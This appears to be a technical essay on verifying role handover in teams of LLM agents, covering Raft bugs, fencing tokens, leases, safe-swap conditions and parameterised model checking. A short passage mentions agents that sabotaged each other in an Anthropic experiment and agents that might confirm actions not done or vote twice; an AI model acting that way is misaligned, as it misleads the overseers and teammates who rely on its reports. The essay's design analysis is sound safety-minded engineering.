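Language models can also help find the invariant, but not if they have to produce all of it at once. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit, a standard protocol in which servers agree to accept or abandon a transaction. After 44 attempts it still had no correct answer. Most of its conditions were plausible, but it kept including some that were too strict. For example, it often assumed that the coordinator abandons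 a transaction only if some server hasn't voted yes. That is false, because a server can crash after all of them have voted yes. The error report didn't show which condition was wrong, so the model went back and forth between versions.

Cao and colleagues then let a conventional search program run the process. The program finds one state that would lead to a violation, prompts the model for conditions that rule it out, and checks each suggestion separately before accepting it. This took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. The method found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried, including the core of MongoDB's reconfiguration protocol, which none of the four older tools in the comparison had solved. The search covers only small groups of servers, so they also proved each result for groups of any size.

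The largest project so far deals with ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification on this scale used to be impractical, since the proof of even a small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. The new proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. A proof checker checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them.

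People do have to read the statement that Claude proved, and it is fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee that 239 test programs don't crash or misuse memory, for inputs below 64 MB and on a model of one type of processor and operating system. The test programs also run on a single thread, so the proofs don't deal with messages that arrive late or in the wrong order, which is how membership changes usually go wrong.

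A smaller example may be more relevant to agent systems. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 patches for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they add that it doesn't show the code is correct. They also say that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

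### Sound algorithms in faulty programs

RethinkDB, another database, shows what can go wrong when those assumptions fail. It used joint consensus, the Raft procedure without the error. Jepsen, which tests databases by deliberately disrupting them, found no inconsistent results as long as the membership stayed fixed. Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016) repeatedly assigned a random set of one to five servers while also splitting the network in half. The database then lost writes it had already confirmed. In one run, two servers accepted writes independently, as if they belonged to separate databases.

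The cause lay outside the Raft code. When RethinkDB removed a server from a group, it wiped the server's storage, and a server that later came back was supposed to get a new identity. But a delayed copy of an old message could bring it back under its old identity, without its stored data. It could then vote a second time in an election, so two servers could become leader in the same term. RethinkDB had a check against old messages, but a workaround for an earlier bug disabled it in this one situation.

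The failure usually took tens to hundreds of rounds of disruption to appear, and finding the cause took weeks. Jepsen says checks inside the running program gave key hints. The checks stopped a server whenever it received a message from a second leader in the same term, which suggested that the fault was in the elections.

Ten years later, such bugs are still common. Lim reports that in 2026 Antithesis, which sells automated testing, found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested. The company has an interest in that result, but it published detailed logs and sent bug reports to the developers. The tests used only three servers and simple random commands, and network faults alone were enough to make the servers' data diverge.

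The most detailed findings concern HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. Raft's specification assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next. To save time, HashiCorp's code handles the leader's regular "still alive" messages separately. If one arrives while the server is voting, it can reset the server's term to a lower number, and the server can later vote twice in the same term. In Antithesis's logs, two servers win term 286, each with a vote from the same third server. The algorithm's proof depends on each server voting at most once per term, and code written for practical reasons broke that rule in both RethinkDB and HashiCorp Raft.

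Another of the HashiCorp bugs arose while the system was reassigning a role. A leader can hand its position to a chosen successor, for example before an upgrade. It sets a flag that blocks new requests and waits until the successor's log is up to date. If the leader loses its position for some other reason during the wait, the log update stops, but the handover routine keeps waiting and never clears the flag. The bug has no visible effect until the same server wins a later election and rejects every request until someone restarts it. Raft's formal specification doesn't include this kind of handover, so no proof about the specification could have ruled out the bug.

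### Role assignments as numbered decisions

An agent team can use Raft's main idea by treating each role assignment as a numbered decision in an agreed log. Entry 7 might record that B is the coder, C the tester and D the committer. To swap B and C, the orchestration layer writes entry 8, and it doesn't start on entry 9 until entry 8 is committed. Each action can then carry its assignment's number, called an epoch, so the system can reject actions that arrive too late. The log also shows who held which role at any time, which helps in checking that the tester of a patch didn't write it.

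If the orchestration layer is one program on one machine, it doesn't need Raft, because there is no second leader to write a competing entry. It can keep the assignments as numbered entries in a file, but the whole team stops if that machine fails. To avoid this, a designer can run copies of the orchestration layer on several machines, which then need an algorithm like Raft to agree on the next assignment.

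RethinkDB's failure suggests another rule, that a replacement agent should always get a new identity. If a new tester takes C's name but not its memory, other agents may rely on C's promises, which the new tester doesn't know about. A similar mismatch occurs when a Claude Code teammate comes back without its role's instructions.

An ordinary program should do the voting, and the agents should only be able to request a change. Raft tolerates servers that crash and messages that get lost, but it assumes that every member follows the protocol. A member has to remember its votes and must never confirm an entry that it hasn't stored. A language model might forget a vote when its context fills up, or confirm something that it hasn't done. An agent like those that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment might well vote twice.

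Some algorithms tolerate members that lie, a type of failure called a Byzantine fault. They need larger groups, with 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones. With four members and one liar, a decision takes three votes. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest. These protocols are also harder to check. In *Verifying Consensus Protocols from LLM-assisted TLA+*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple model of malicious behaviour misses serious flaws, while a detailed one has too many states to search.

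The limit on the number of faulty members is also hard to justify for agents. If all four voters are copies of one model, a message that misleads one may well mislead the other three.

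## Taking over a task from an agent that may still be working

A log of numbered assignments determines which agent holds the committer role, but it doesn't stop the previous committer from working. Suppose D, the committer, has sent nothing for ten minutes. It may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a long answer from its language model. If D has crashed, no more patches will be merged until the orchestration layer starts a replacement, E. But if D is only slow, starting E leaves the team with two agents acting as committer.

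### Slow agents and dead agents

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) shows that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that processes exchanging messages will all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, if even one of them may stop without warning. The result assumes that the network delivers every message, but possibly after a very long delay, and that the processes have no synchronized clocks, so none of them can tell a dead process from a slow one.

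To see why, suppose three copies of the orchestration layer vote on whether to replace D. D stays if all three vote to keep it and goes if all three vote to replace it. If the starting votes always fixed the outcome, then switching them from "keep" to "replace" one copy at a time would at some point change the outcome through a single copy's vote. But that copy might crash before it sends anything. The other two would then receive the same messages however it had voted, and would reach the same decision. So for at least one set of starting votes, the outcome depends on timing or on a crash.

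The rest of the proof shows that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open forever. A single step by one copy has to settle the decision. If that copy stalls at that point, the others can't tell whether it took the step. They can't safely decide without it, and it may be dead, so they can't wait for it either. Fischer and colleagues use this to construct a run in which every copy keeps working and every message arrives, but no copy ever decides.

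Such a run violates liveness but not safety, since the copies never make conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues add that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, which can make assumptions about timing or require only that a decision is reached with probability 1. Raft, for example, uses timeouts of random length. Its elections could fail forever in theory, but they rarely fail many times in a row.

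If the orchestration layer is one program, it can replace D without a vote, but it still can't determine whether D has failed. Even if D's process is running on the same machine, it may be waiting for a response from the model provider that will never come.

### Suspecting the wrong agent

Eleven years later, Chandra and Toueg asked how much information about crashes is enough to make agreement possible. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), they gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. It is easy to achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

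Processes can reach agreement with an unreliable failure detector, provided a majority of them keep working. For each crashed process, some working process must eventually suspect it permanently, and at least one working process must eventually no longer be suspected. The detector can wrongly suspect every other working process forever. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the processes may never decide, but they still never reach conflicting decisions. A takeover procedure should have the same property, so that a false suspicion delays the team but doesn't damage its work.

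The usual detector relies on regular "alive" messages. If a process stays silent for too long, the others suspect it has failed. If a message arrives after all, they withdraw the suspicion and allow more time in future. This works well for database servers, which normally answer within milliseconds, so ten seconds of silence is strong evidence of a fault. A language-model agent may answer in two seconds or take twenty minutes to reason, and it may be waiting for a test suite to finish or for its provider's usage limit to reset.

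Suppose a task takes 50 model calls and 2% of calls last longer than ten minutes. If call lengths are independent, a ten-minute timeout has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of flagging a healthy agent as crashed at least once during the task. A one-hour timeout would prevent most of these mistakes, but a real crash could then go unnoticed for an hour.

"Alive" messages are also weaker evidence of progress for agents than for servers, because the program that runs the agent can send them every few seconds while the model repeats the same failed step. The orchestration layer could instead watch for new output or finished tool calls, but a long test run produces neither until it ends.

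According to Chandra and Toueg, Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, made every suspicion of a crash true by forcing any wrongly suspected process to crash. An orchestration layer can likewise kill D before starting E. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't recall requests that D has already sent, and the order to stop may never arrive if D's machine has lost its connection to the orchestration layer.

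### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a lock that expires. If D holds the committer role on a lease and crashes, the role becomes free when the lease expires, even if no one is sure that D is dead. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for using such locks. One is to save effort, and if the lock fails, two workers do the same job or a customer gets the same email twice. The other is to protect correctness, in which case a failure may lead to a corrupted file or a patient getting the wrong dose of a drug. Two agents researching the same question only waste effort, but two committers can corrupt the codebase.

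The following sequence adapts Kleppmann's example to the team:

1. The lease service makes D the committer for ten minutes, in epoch 33.
2. D reads a file from the main codebase, prepares a new version with patch 7 and stalls.
3. The lease expires, and the service makes E the committer in epoch 34.
4. E merges patch 8, which changes the same file.
5. D's model call returns, and D writes its version of the file.

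D's version doesn't contain patch 8, so E's work is gone. The lease service worked correctly and never recorded more than one committer at a time, so the single committer property held in every state. The property didn't prevent the damage because it only covers who holds the role, and the damage came from an agent that had lost it. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

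D could check its lease just before writing, but it might stall between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

To fix this, the codebase can check the epoch of each write. Each write carries the epoch in which the agent received the role, and the codebase rejects any write whose epoch is lower than the highest it has received. Engineers call a number used this way a fencing token. In the example, the codebase has already received epoch 34 when D's write arrives with epoch 33, so it rejects the write. This works even if D is slow or confused, because the check doesn't depend on D's behaviour or on anyone's clock.

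E can still overwrite D's write if it arrives after E has read the file but before E has written anything. The codebase accepts D's write because it hasn't yet received epoch 34. E can prevent this by registering its epoch with the codebase before reading the file. The documentation for Hazelcast, a data platform with a lock of this kind, describes the same order. The new lock holder passes its token to the shared service, which from then on rejects the old holder.

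| When D's late write arrives | Lease only | Codebase checks epochs | Codebase checks epochs and E registers before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After E reads, before E writes | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| After E writes | Accepts it | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The rule now applies to actions and requires that the epochs of accepted writes never decrease. Unlike the single committer property, this rule can be enforced by the codebase alone, using one stored number.

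Git normally rejects changes prepared from an outdated copy, which would stop D's first attempt. But a coding agent that gets this error will often fetch the latest version, merge in its own changes and try again. The second attempt would succeed even though D still lacks the committer role. An epoch check would reject both attempts.

etcd, a data store that many companies use for locks, warns in its own documentation that a lease can expire while its holder still believes it is valid. The project supplies two small programs that reproduce the problem and the repair, so a designer can watch a stale write get through.

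Kleppmann was arguing against Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis database that produces no fencing tokens. Redlock gives a client the lock if a majority of five servers agree. Any two majorities share at least one server, which should stop two clients from holding the lock at once. But if one client gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3, and server 3's clock then jumps forward, server 3 treats the lock as expired and a second client can get it from servers 3, 4 and 5. antirez (2016), who designed Redlock, replied that he wanted to move people away from less reliable arrangements, such as a single Redis server. That is a fair defence for locks that only save effort, but two committers need a stronger guarantee.

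### Tools that don't check

As committer, D may be able to release software, close tickets or write to customers as well as change the codebase. If the tool for any of these actions doesn't check epochs, D can still use it after losing its role. Any helper D has started can also keep using it, so helpers need to carry the epoch of the agent that started them. Withdrawing D's permissions also helps, but it can't stop a request that a tool has already accepted.

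Many outside services have no field for an epoch. A designer can put an ordinary program, a gateway, in front of such a service. The gateway holds the only password and forwards only requests from the current epoch. This leaves a smaller version of the original problem, because a request can pass the gateway in epoch 33 and reach the service in epoch 34. To be safe, the gateway has to wait for an answer to every old request before it lets E begin. If an answer never comes, the gateway can't distinguish a slow service from a lost request.

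### Actions that can't be repeated

Fencing stops D from acting after it loses the role, but it doesn't stop E from repeating something D had already finished. Suppose D pays a supplier in epoch 33 and crashes before recording the payment. E finds the bill still marked unpaid and pays it again. An epoch check allows the second payment because E holds the role.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a ticket as closed is idempotent, but adding a comment to it isn't. Many payment services make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of making the payment again.

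The key has to come from the orchestration layer and identify the step in the task, such as "job 12, pay the supplier". If each agent makes up its own key, E's will differ from D's. Deriving the key from the content doesn't work well either, since two language models asked to write the same email will word it differently.

Idempotent actions still need fencing. Suppose D sets a product's price to £10, E later sets it to £12, and a delayed copy of D's request then arrives. Setting the price to £10 is idempotent, but the delayed request still overwrites E's newer price.

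Some actions are neither idempotent nor reversible. Nobody can unsend an email or recover the only copy of a deleted file. The orchestration layer can record each such action before it starts and again when it finishes. If E finds a start without a finish, it can query the service to check whether the action took place. If the result is unclear, E has to risk either repeating the action or leaving it undone. Risking a duplicate is usually better for a reminder email, but for a large payment it is better to stop and ask a person.

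The designer can also prevent agents from taking irreversible actions themselves. D would only draft the email, and the orchestration layer would send it after checking that D still held the role. The slow, unpredictable work would then be finished before anything irreversible began.

### Waiting for a safe moment

A planned handover is easier because the old agent is still working and can cooperate. Engineers studied this problem long before language models, since banks and hospitals need to replace parts of a program without shutting it down. In *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) proposed a condition called quiescence. A component is quiescent if it has no job of its own in progress and won't start one, it isn't serving another component's job, and no other component has started or will start a job that needs it.

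Suppose the designer wants to replace C, the tester. Every task eventually needs a test, so C can't be quiescent while any task is open. A has to stop opening tasks and the team has to finish the open ones before the designer can replace C. If the longest open task still needs three hours, the designer has to wait that long, even though C may be idle for most of it.

Tranquillity, a weaker condition that Vandewoude and colleagues proposed later, allows the swap sooner. C only has to be idle, with no neighbour in the middle of a job that has already used C and may need it again. Jobs that have finished with C or haven't reached it yet don't block the swap. But in a team with many overlapping jobs, C may never meet this condition unless someone holds back new work.

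Tranquillity can also be unsafe. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues give a counterexample in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (2017). A web portal gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the login component to verify it. Between the two requests, the login component is tranquil because the portal has finished with it and the processing component hasn't used it yet. If an engineer replaces the login component at that point with a new version that uses different encryption, the verification fails.

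The same thing can happen when C, the tester, is replaced. A gets a report from C saying that patch 7 passed "apart from the known failures", and sends it to D. D then asks the tester which failures those are. If a new agent has replaced C in the meantime, the new agent doesn't know. Tranquillity doesn't rule this out because it covers only each component's direct interactions with C, and A's job reaches C a second time through D.

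Baresi and colleagues propose a condition called version consistency, which requires each job, including everything it sets off indirectly, to use only the old component or only the new one. They verified their algorithm for tracking this with a model checker, and found that it allowed updates sooner and with less interruption than quiescence did.

They also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a swap is safe. Suppose a program calls a component with the input 2, then calls it again with the first answer, and the final result should be 0. The old component always returns 0. The new one returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1, and for any other input it runs some program h before returning 0. Either component gives the right result if it handles both calls. But if the swap comes between the calls, the new component receives 0 from the old one and runs h. The result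 is then correct only if h eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. This limit doesn't apply to a finite model of the orchestration layer, because a checker can search it completely. For arbitrary code, designers need a rule such as quiescence, which sometimes delays a swap that would have been harmless.

All three conditions assume that jobs end. An agent that stalls in the middle of a job never becomes quiescent, so an unplanned takeover still needs fencing. Version consistency also assumes a fixed list of which components can call which, which doesn't hold if agents can start helpers or message whomever they like. It further assumes that the swap takes no time, but a successor may have to read a long history before it can start.

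### Choosing a successor

In the 2000s, robotics researchers studied how to choose which agent should take over a task. *A capabilities-based model for adaptive organizations* (DeLoach, Oyenan and Matson, 2008) describes OMACS, a model that lets a team of agents reorganise itself during a run. In one example, all the robots in a search-and-rescue team search until one finds a victim, and then a robot with a suitable arm has to become the rescuer. If its arm breaks, the team has to decide whether another robot should take over.

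OMACS represents an organisation by its goals, roles, agents, capabilities and current assignments, and the policies that restrict those assignments. Each role requires certain capabilities, and each agent has each capability to a degree between 0 and 1. The model uses these degrees to derive how well each agent can play each role. Another function scores whole sets of assignments, so the team can look for the best set the policies allow.

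Suppose C fails and the team needs a new tester. The role requires running the test suite and understanding the code. A designer might score an agent at 0 if it lacks either capability and otherwise average its scores for the two.

| Candidate | Running tests | Understanding code | Score as tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the planner | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, the coder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| E, a new agent | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

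B has the highest score, but it wrote the patch that needs testing. DeLoach and colleagues use a matching rule in their conference example, where nobody may ever review their own paper. Under that rule, the role goes to E, even if B has already given up the coder role.

Zhong and DeLoach (2011), in *Runtime Models for Automatic Reorganization of Multi-Robot Systems*, built a reusable framework for robot teams on OMACS. OMACS is harder to apply to language models. A robot's broken arm is easy to detect, but a language model's ability to judge code varies from one patch to the next, and copies of the same model would all get nearly the same score. The copies usually differ in their tools and in what they have already read, both of which the orchestration layer can record. OMACS can pick E as the best tester, but the team still needs a safe way to transfer the testing role from C to E.

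### Verifying the change itself

Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng of Michigan State University developed a method for checking such a change. In a talk on the approach, Cheng divides the requirements into local properties, which apply to one version of the system; global properties, which apply throughout; and transitional properties, which apply during the change. Engineers model the versions and the changes between them, then check the models with a model checker before they write the program.

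For the handover from D to E, a local property might be that D merges patches in the order they passed. Tested merge is a global property because it has to hold before, during and after the handover. A transitional property might be that, before E begins, D completes or abandons every merge it has started.

Zhang and Cheng also describe three ways of making the change. In a one-point adaptation, the system switches from the old behaviour to the new in a single step. In a guided adaptation, the system first restricts the old behaviour until it reaches a safe point, for example by letting D finish its current merge but start no others. In an overlap adaptation, the new behaviour starts before the old one has ended, so E takes new patches while D finishes its last one.

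An overlap keeps the team busy, but it breaks the single committer property, and a codebase that checks epochs would reject D's last merge. The designer would have to allow that merge explicitly and keep E away from the files it affects. A guided handover is slower but much easier to specify. It still needs a time limit, after which it becomes a takeover, in case D never finishes.

Checking every change separately soon becomes a lot of work. The team of five in the earlier example has 120 possible assignments, which allows 120 × 119 = 14,280 changes. A designer can avoid most of this work by allowing only a few kinds of change, such as replacing one agent at a time with a new one.

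### Adaptive Role Reassignment

*Adaptive Multi-Agent Role Reassignment over Model Context Protocol for Resilient AI Orchestration* applies the idea of a handover to language-model agents. The preprint's protocol, Adaptive Role Reassignment, extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It adds RoleState, a snapshot of an agent's conversation, tool use and pending actions, and RoleSwap, a message that securely transfers the snapshot to a new agent. A policy triggers the swap based on measures of performance and confidence.

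The protocol was tested against teams with fixed roles, in artificial stress tests and in data-analysis and news-summary tasks. It raised task completion by 28% in the best case and cut recovery time by more than 35%, with negligible overhead. Teams with fixed roles can't replace a failed agent, so they are bound to do badly when agents fail, and the gain may come from having any replacement at all. Restarting the same agent from a saved snapshot would be a more demanding comparison.

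The protocol addresses one major problem by giving the successor a list of pending actions, which makes it less likely to forget them. But the abstract doesn't mention epochs, idempotent actions, waiting for a safe moment or any formal verification. These would matter more here than in most systems because a policy that reacts to low confidence will often replace an agent that is still running. The stale committer would therefore be a routine case. If the snapshot lists a merge as pending and the old agent is about to perform it, both agents may perform it. The tests would be unlikely to reveal this because a duplicate summary of a news story does little harm.

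AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) announced that MCP would become stateless, and noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the new version drops the opening handshake and the session identifier. A tool therefore can't rely on an MCP session to work out which agent is calling and in which role. Each request would have to include that information, which is a good reason to include the epoch as well.

### What the successor needs to know

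For ordinary software, Baresi and colleagues treat state transfer as a function that turns the old component's state into a starting state for the new one, which an engineer can write and test. But much of an agent's state is text in its context, including half-formed plans, reasons for rejecting an approach and informal promises to other agents. Some of this text may never reach the orchestration layer, and some providers don't show customers a model's full reasoning.

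Copying the old agent's whole context preserves the most information, but it can also pass on whatever made that agent fail. Long histories also cost more to process. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *RCR-Router* that costs can rise substantially when several agents repeatedly process overlapping material or material irrelevant to their roles. A summary costs less to process, but an agent that has crashed can't write one.

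It therefore makes sense to separate the information the team needs for safety from the information that only helps the successor work well. The current epoch, test results, authorship of patches, unfinished actions with their keys, and promises to other agents belong in the orchestration layer's log, and the agent should write them there as it works. A promise that exists only in D's context shouldn't count as binding. If C is relying on D not to merge patch 9 before Friday, the orchestration layer should record that as a rule and block any earlier merge, whichever agent is committer.

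The rest can be incomplete. If E never learns why D rejected an approach, E may waste an hour retrying it, but this won't let E merge an untested patch. A designer can test this separation by killing agents at random points and giving each successor only the log. If a successor breaks a safety property, either the log lacked something essential or nothing was enforcing the property.

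## Proving a property for any number of helpers

If a team can start any number of helpers, a model checker can't search every possible team. The designer instead needs to solve the parameterised verification problem, which is to determine whether a property holds no matter how many helpers follow the same program, called the template.

### Why no program can always answer

*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) gives a short version of the argument using a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells and reads or writes one symbol at a time.

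Each helper represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's current state. When the head moves, the helper passes that state to its left or right neighbour. Each helper needs very little memory, yet n helpers can simulate any computation that uses at most n cells.

Suppose the property is that no helper ever reaches the state "accept". If the machine accepts its input, it uses only a finite number of cells to do so, so a large enough team violates the property. If the machine never accepts, no team violates it. A program that could check this property for all team sizes could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine accepts its input, which is impossible.

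This limits automatic methods, but people can still prove particular systems correct. Schultz and colleagues proved MongoDB's protocol correct for any number of servers by finding an invariant themselves. The argument for the limit also applies only when helpers can tell their left neighbour from their right. If helpers have no identities and can't single each other out, a program can check much more about them.

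### When a few sizes settle every size

Some systems have a cutoff, a size c such that a property holds for every size if it holds for all sizes up to c. *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (Namjoshi, 1998) presents cutoffs that Namjoshi and Allen Emerson found for token rings. In these rings, the processes form a circle and pass a token in one direction. The token carries no data, and a process that holds it must eventually pass it on.

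| What the property mentions | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One process | Everyone who asks for a turn gets one | 2 |
| A process and the next one | Two neighbours never use a shared tool at once | 3 |
| Any two processes | No two processes are ever in the critical section together | 4 |
| A process, the next one and any third | Processes start their tasks in circular order | 5 |

A ring of four is enough for any two processes. The ring looks the same from every position, so it doesn't matter which process we choose first. The second is either the next process, the previous one or one further away, and a ring of four contains all three cases. A stretch of other processes affects these two as a single process would, because the token goes in and eventually comes out. The property can't refer to "the next step", since the token takes more steps to cross a longer stretch.

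If the right to merge circulated among helpers in this way, checking rings of up to four would prove the single committer property for 4,000 helpers. But Namjoshi shows that the problem becomes undecidable if the token carries even one bit. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) extends the cutoffs to other networks. For properties about k processes, the cutoff is k + 1 if every process can pass the token to every other. However, the problem is undecidable in general if processes can choose where to send the token.

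A handoff between language-model agents usually carries text, and the sender often chooses the recipient. To check a safety property, a designer can leave the text and the choice of recipient out of the model. The token can then go to any neighbour, which may act as if it had received any message. This model includes every run of the real system and many that the real system cannot produce, so a safety property that holds in the model also holds in the real system. However, the checker may report a violation that the real messages would have prevented.

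Other cutoffs depend on the template. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, surveys systems in which a process can check the others' states before it acts. If it can only test whether some other process is in a given state, the cutoff is the number of states in the template plus two, so a six-state helper requires checking teams of up to eight. Verifying a property for any number of processes becomes undecidable if a process can also test whether all the others are in given states.

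### Counting helpers instead of naming them

If helpers are interchangeable, a model only needs to track how many are in each state, not which ones. German and Sistla (1992) used this idea in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* to verify systems with one control process and any number of identical users. In an agent team, the orchestration layer is the control process. With 1,000 helpers and three possible states each, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations if the model tracks each helper separately, but only 501,501 if it counts the helpers in each state.

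Suppose the helpers share one lock on the codebase, and each helper is either idle, waiting for the lock, or holding it. Let i, w and h be the numbers of idle, waiting and holding helpers, and let f be 1 if the lock is free and 0 otherwise. At the start there are no helpers and the lock is free.

| Step | Requires | i | w | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a helper | Nothing | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
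| Ask for the lock | An idle helper | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the lock | A waiting helper and a free lock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Return the lock | A holder | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Stop a helper | An idle helper | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum h + f is 1 at the start. Taking the lock raises h by one and lowers f by one, returning it does the reverse, and the other steps change neither. By induction, h + f = 1 after any number of steps and with any number of helpers. Since f is never negative, at most one helper holds the lock.

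The condition h ≤ 1 isn't inductive by itself. It allows a state in which one helper holds the lock while the lock is marked free, so a second helper could take it.

The model needs no separate step for a crash, because a crashed helper simply takes no more steps. But if a helper crashes while holding the lock, the others wait forever. Esparza points out this danger for any system whose members can leave at any time.

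The designer therefore adds a takeover, in which the orchestration layer marks the lock as free if the holder has been silent for too long. This raises f by one but leaves h unchanged, because the holder may still be working, so h + f is now 2. Two helpers are enough to cause a violation. Both ask for the lock, the first takes it and stalls, the takeover frees it, and the second takes it too.

Using epochs fixes the proof. The takeover first raises the epoch that the codebase accepts and then frees the lock. The old holder is now stale, so the codebase rejects its writes. Let s count the stale helpers, and let h count only the holders with the current epoch.

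| Step | Requires | i | h | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty takeover | A holder | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Repaired takeover | A holder | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Stale helper becomes idle | A stale helper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Now h + f = 1 after every step, even if s grows without limit. The orchestration layer must also check the epoch when a helper returns the lock, because a stale helper could otherwise free a lock that another helper holds. During a takeover, the orchestration layer must free the lock last, because freeing it first could let two helpers briefly write at once. Epoch numbers keep rising, but the model stays simple because the proof only needs to distinguish current from stale.

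### Letting a program find the invariant

A program can do the whole proof for systems like this pool. It starts with the states to avoid, h ≥ 2, and works backwards, repeatedly adding every state that can reach the set in one step. The first new states have a holder, a waiting helper and a free lock. Since the team can start a waiting helper, further steps back add every state with h ≥ 1 and f ≥ 1. The search also adds f ≥ 2 and then finds nothing new.

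The starting state (h = 0, f = 1) isn't in the set, so the pool is safe. The states outside the set are exactly those with h + f ≤ 1, which is almost the invariant from the hand proof. If the program runs the same search on the faulty takeover, it reaches the starting state and can print the steps to the violation.

The search works because extra helpers can't prevent a violation. If five helpers can reach a bad state, so can six. A short list of minimum counts can therefore describe infinitely many states, and a theorem guarantees that the list eventually stops changing. *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols* (Esparza, Finkel and Mayr, 1999) showed that such a search also always finishes when agents can broadcast, for example when one "cancel" message makes every waiting helper idle at once.

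Finishing can still take far too long. Esparza's survey gives these worst-case costs for checking whether any process can reach an unsafe state:

| How processes communicate | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Broadcast | Outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Shared store with a lock, or pairwise messages with a leader | Exponential memory |
| Shared store without a lock, with a leader | NP-complete |
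| Pairwise messages without a leader | Polynomial time |

Many agent teams belong in the second row because their orchestration layer acts as a leader. The rows describe worst cases, and researchers have used such algorithms to verify many real multithreaded programs.

Liveness is harder to verify. Esparza and two colleagues proved that it is undecidable for broadcast protocols, and that no program can even determine in every case whether a protocol can run forever. Bloem and colleagues report that both safety and liveness are decidable if agents only exchange messages in pairs, without broadcasts.

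In the helper pool, a waiting helper may never get the lock because others can always take it first. A first-come, first-served queue fixes this, but the counts don't record the order in which helpers arrived. The designer can instead prove the queue correct by hand. A helper moves up whenever the lock becomes free, newcomers join behind it, and takeovers remove silent holders. So every helper that keeps waiting eventually gets the lock, though a slow one may lose it before it finishes.

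### Agents that join, leave and change their links

Classical parameterised verification allows any number of agents but keeps that number fixed during each run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets agents join and leave at any moment. Each newcomer gets an identity that no agent has used before. All agents follow one template, although the results extend to any finite number of templates.

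The general problem is again undecidable. Kouvaros and colleagues found one class of systems for which a program can always decide whether a property holds, and another for which it sometimes can. Their tool, MCMAS-OP, handles both. They assume that only finitely many different agents ever join a run. This is reasonable for drones, since someone has to build each one. Starting a helper takes only tokens, so an agent team needs a limit on total token use to guarantee that the number of agents is finite.

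The running example is a tunnel that only one train may use at a time. If a train leaves the system while it is inside the tunnel, the signal stays red forever, just as a crashed helper keeps its lock. Also, a train can approach only if the set of the other trains' actions contains "wait" and nothing else, so a train that is alone never gets in, because that set is empty. The trains are safe in both cases, so checking only the safety property would reveal neither problem.

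Reconfiguration can also change which agents communicate with each other. *Reconfigurable Interaction for MAS Modelling* (Abd Alrahman, Perelli and Piterman, 2020) introduced ReCiPe, a formal language in which agents can change their communication links during a run. A sender can address any free robot of a given type instead of a named robot. In the paper's factory example, a production line broadcasts a request for robots that includes the name of a private channel, and the robots that join the team connect to that channel. The line can send an assembly message on it only when every connected robot is ready.

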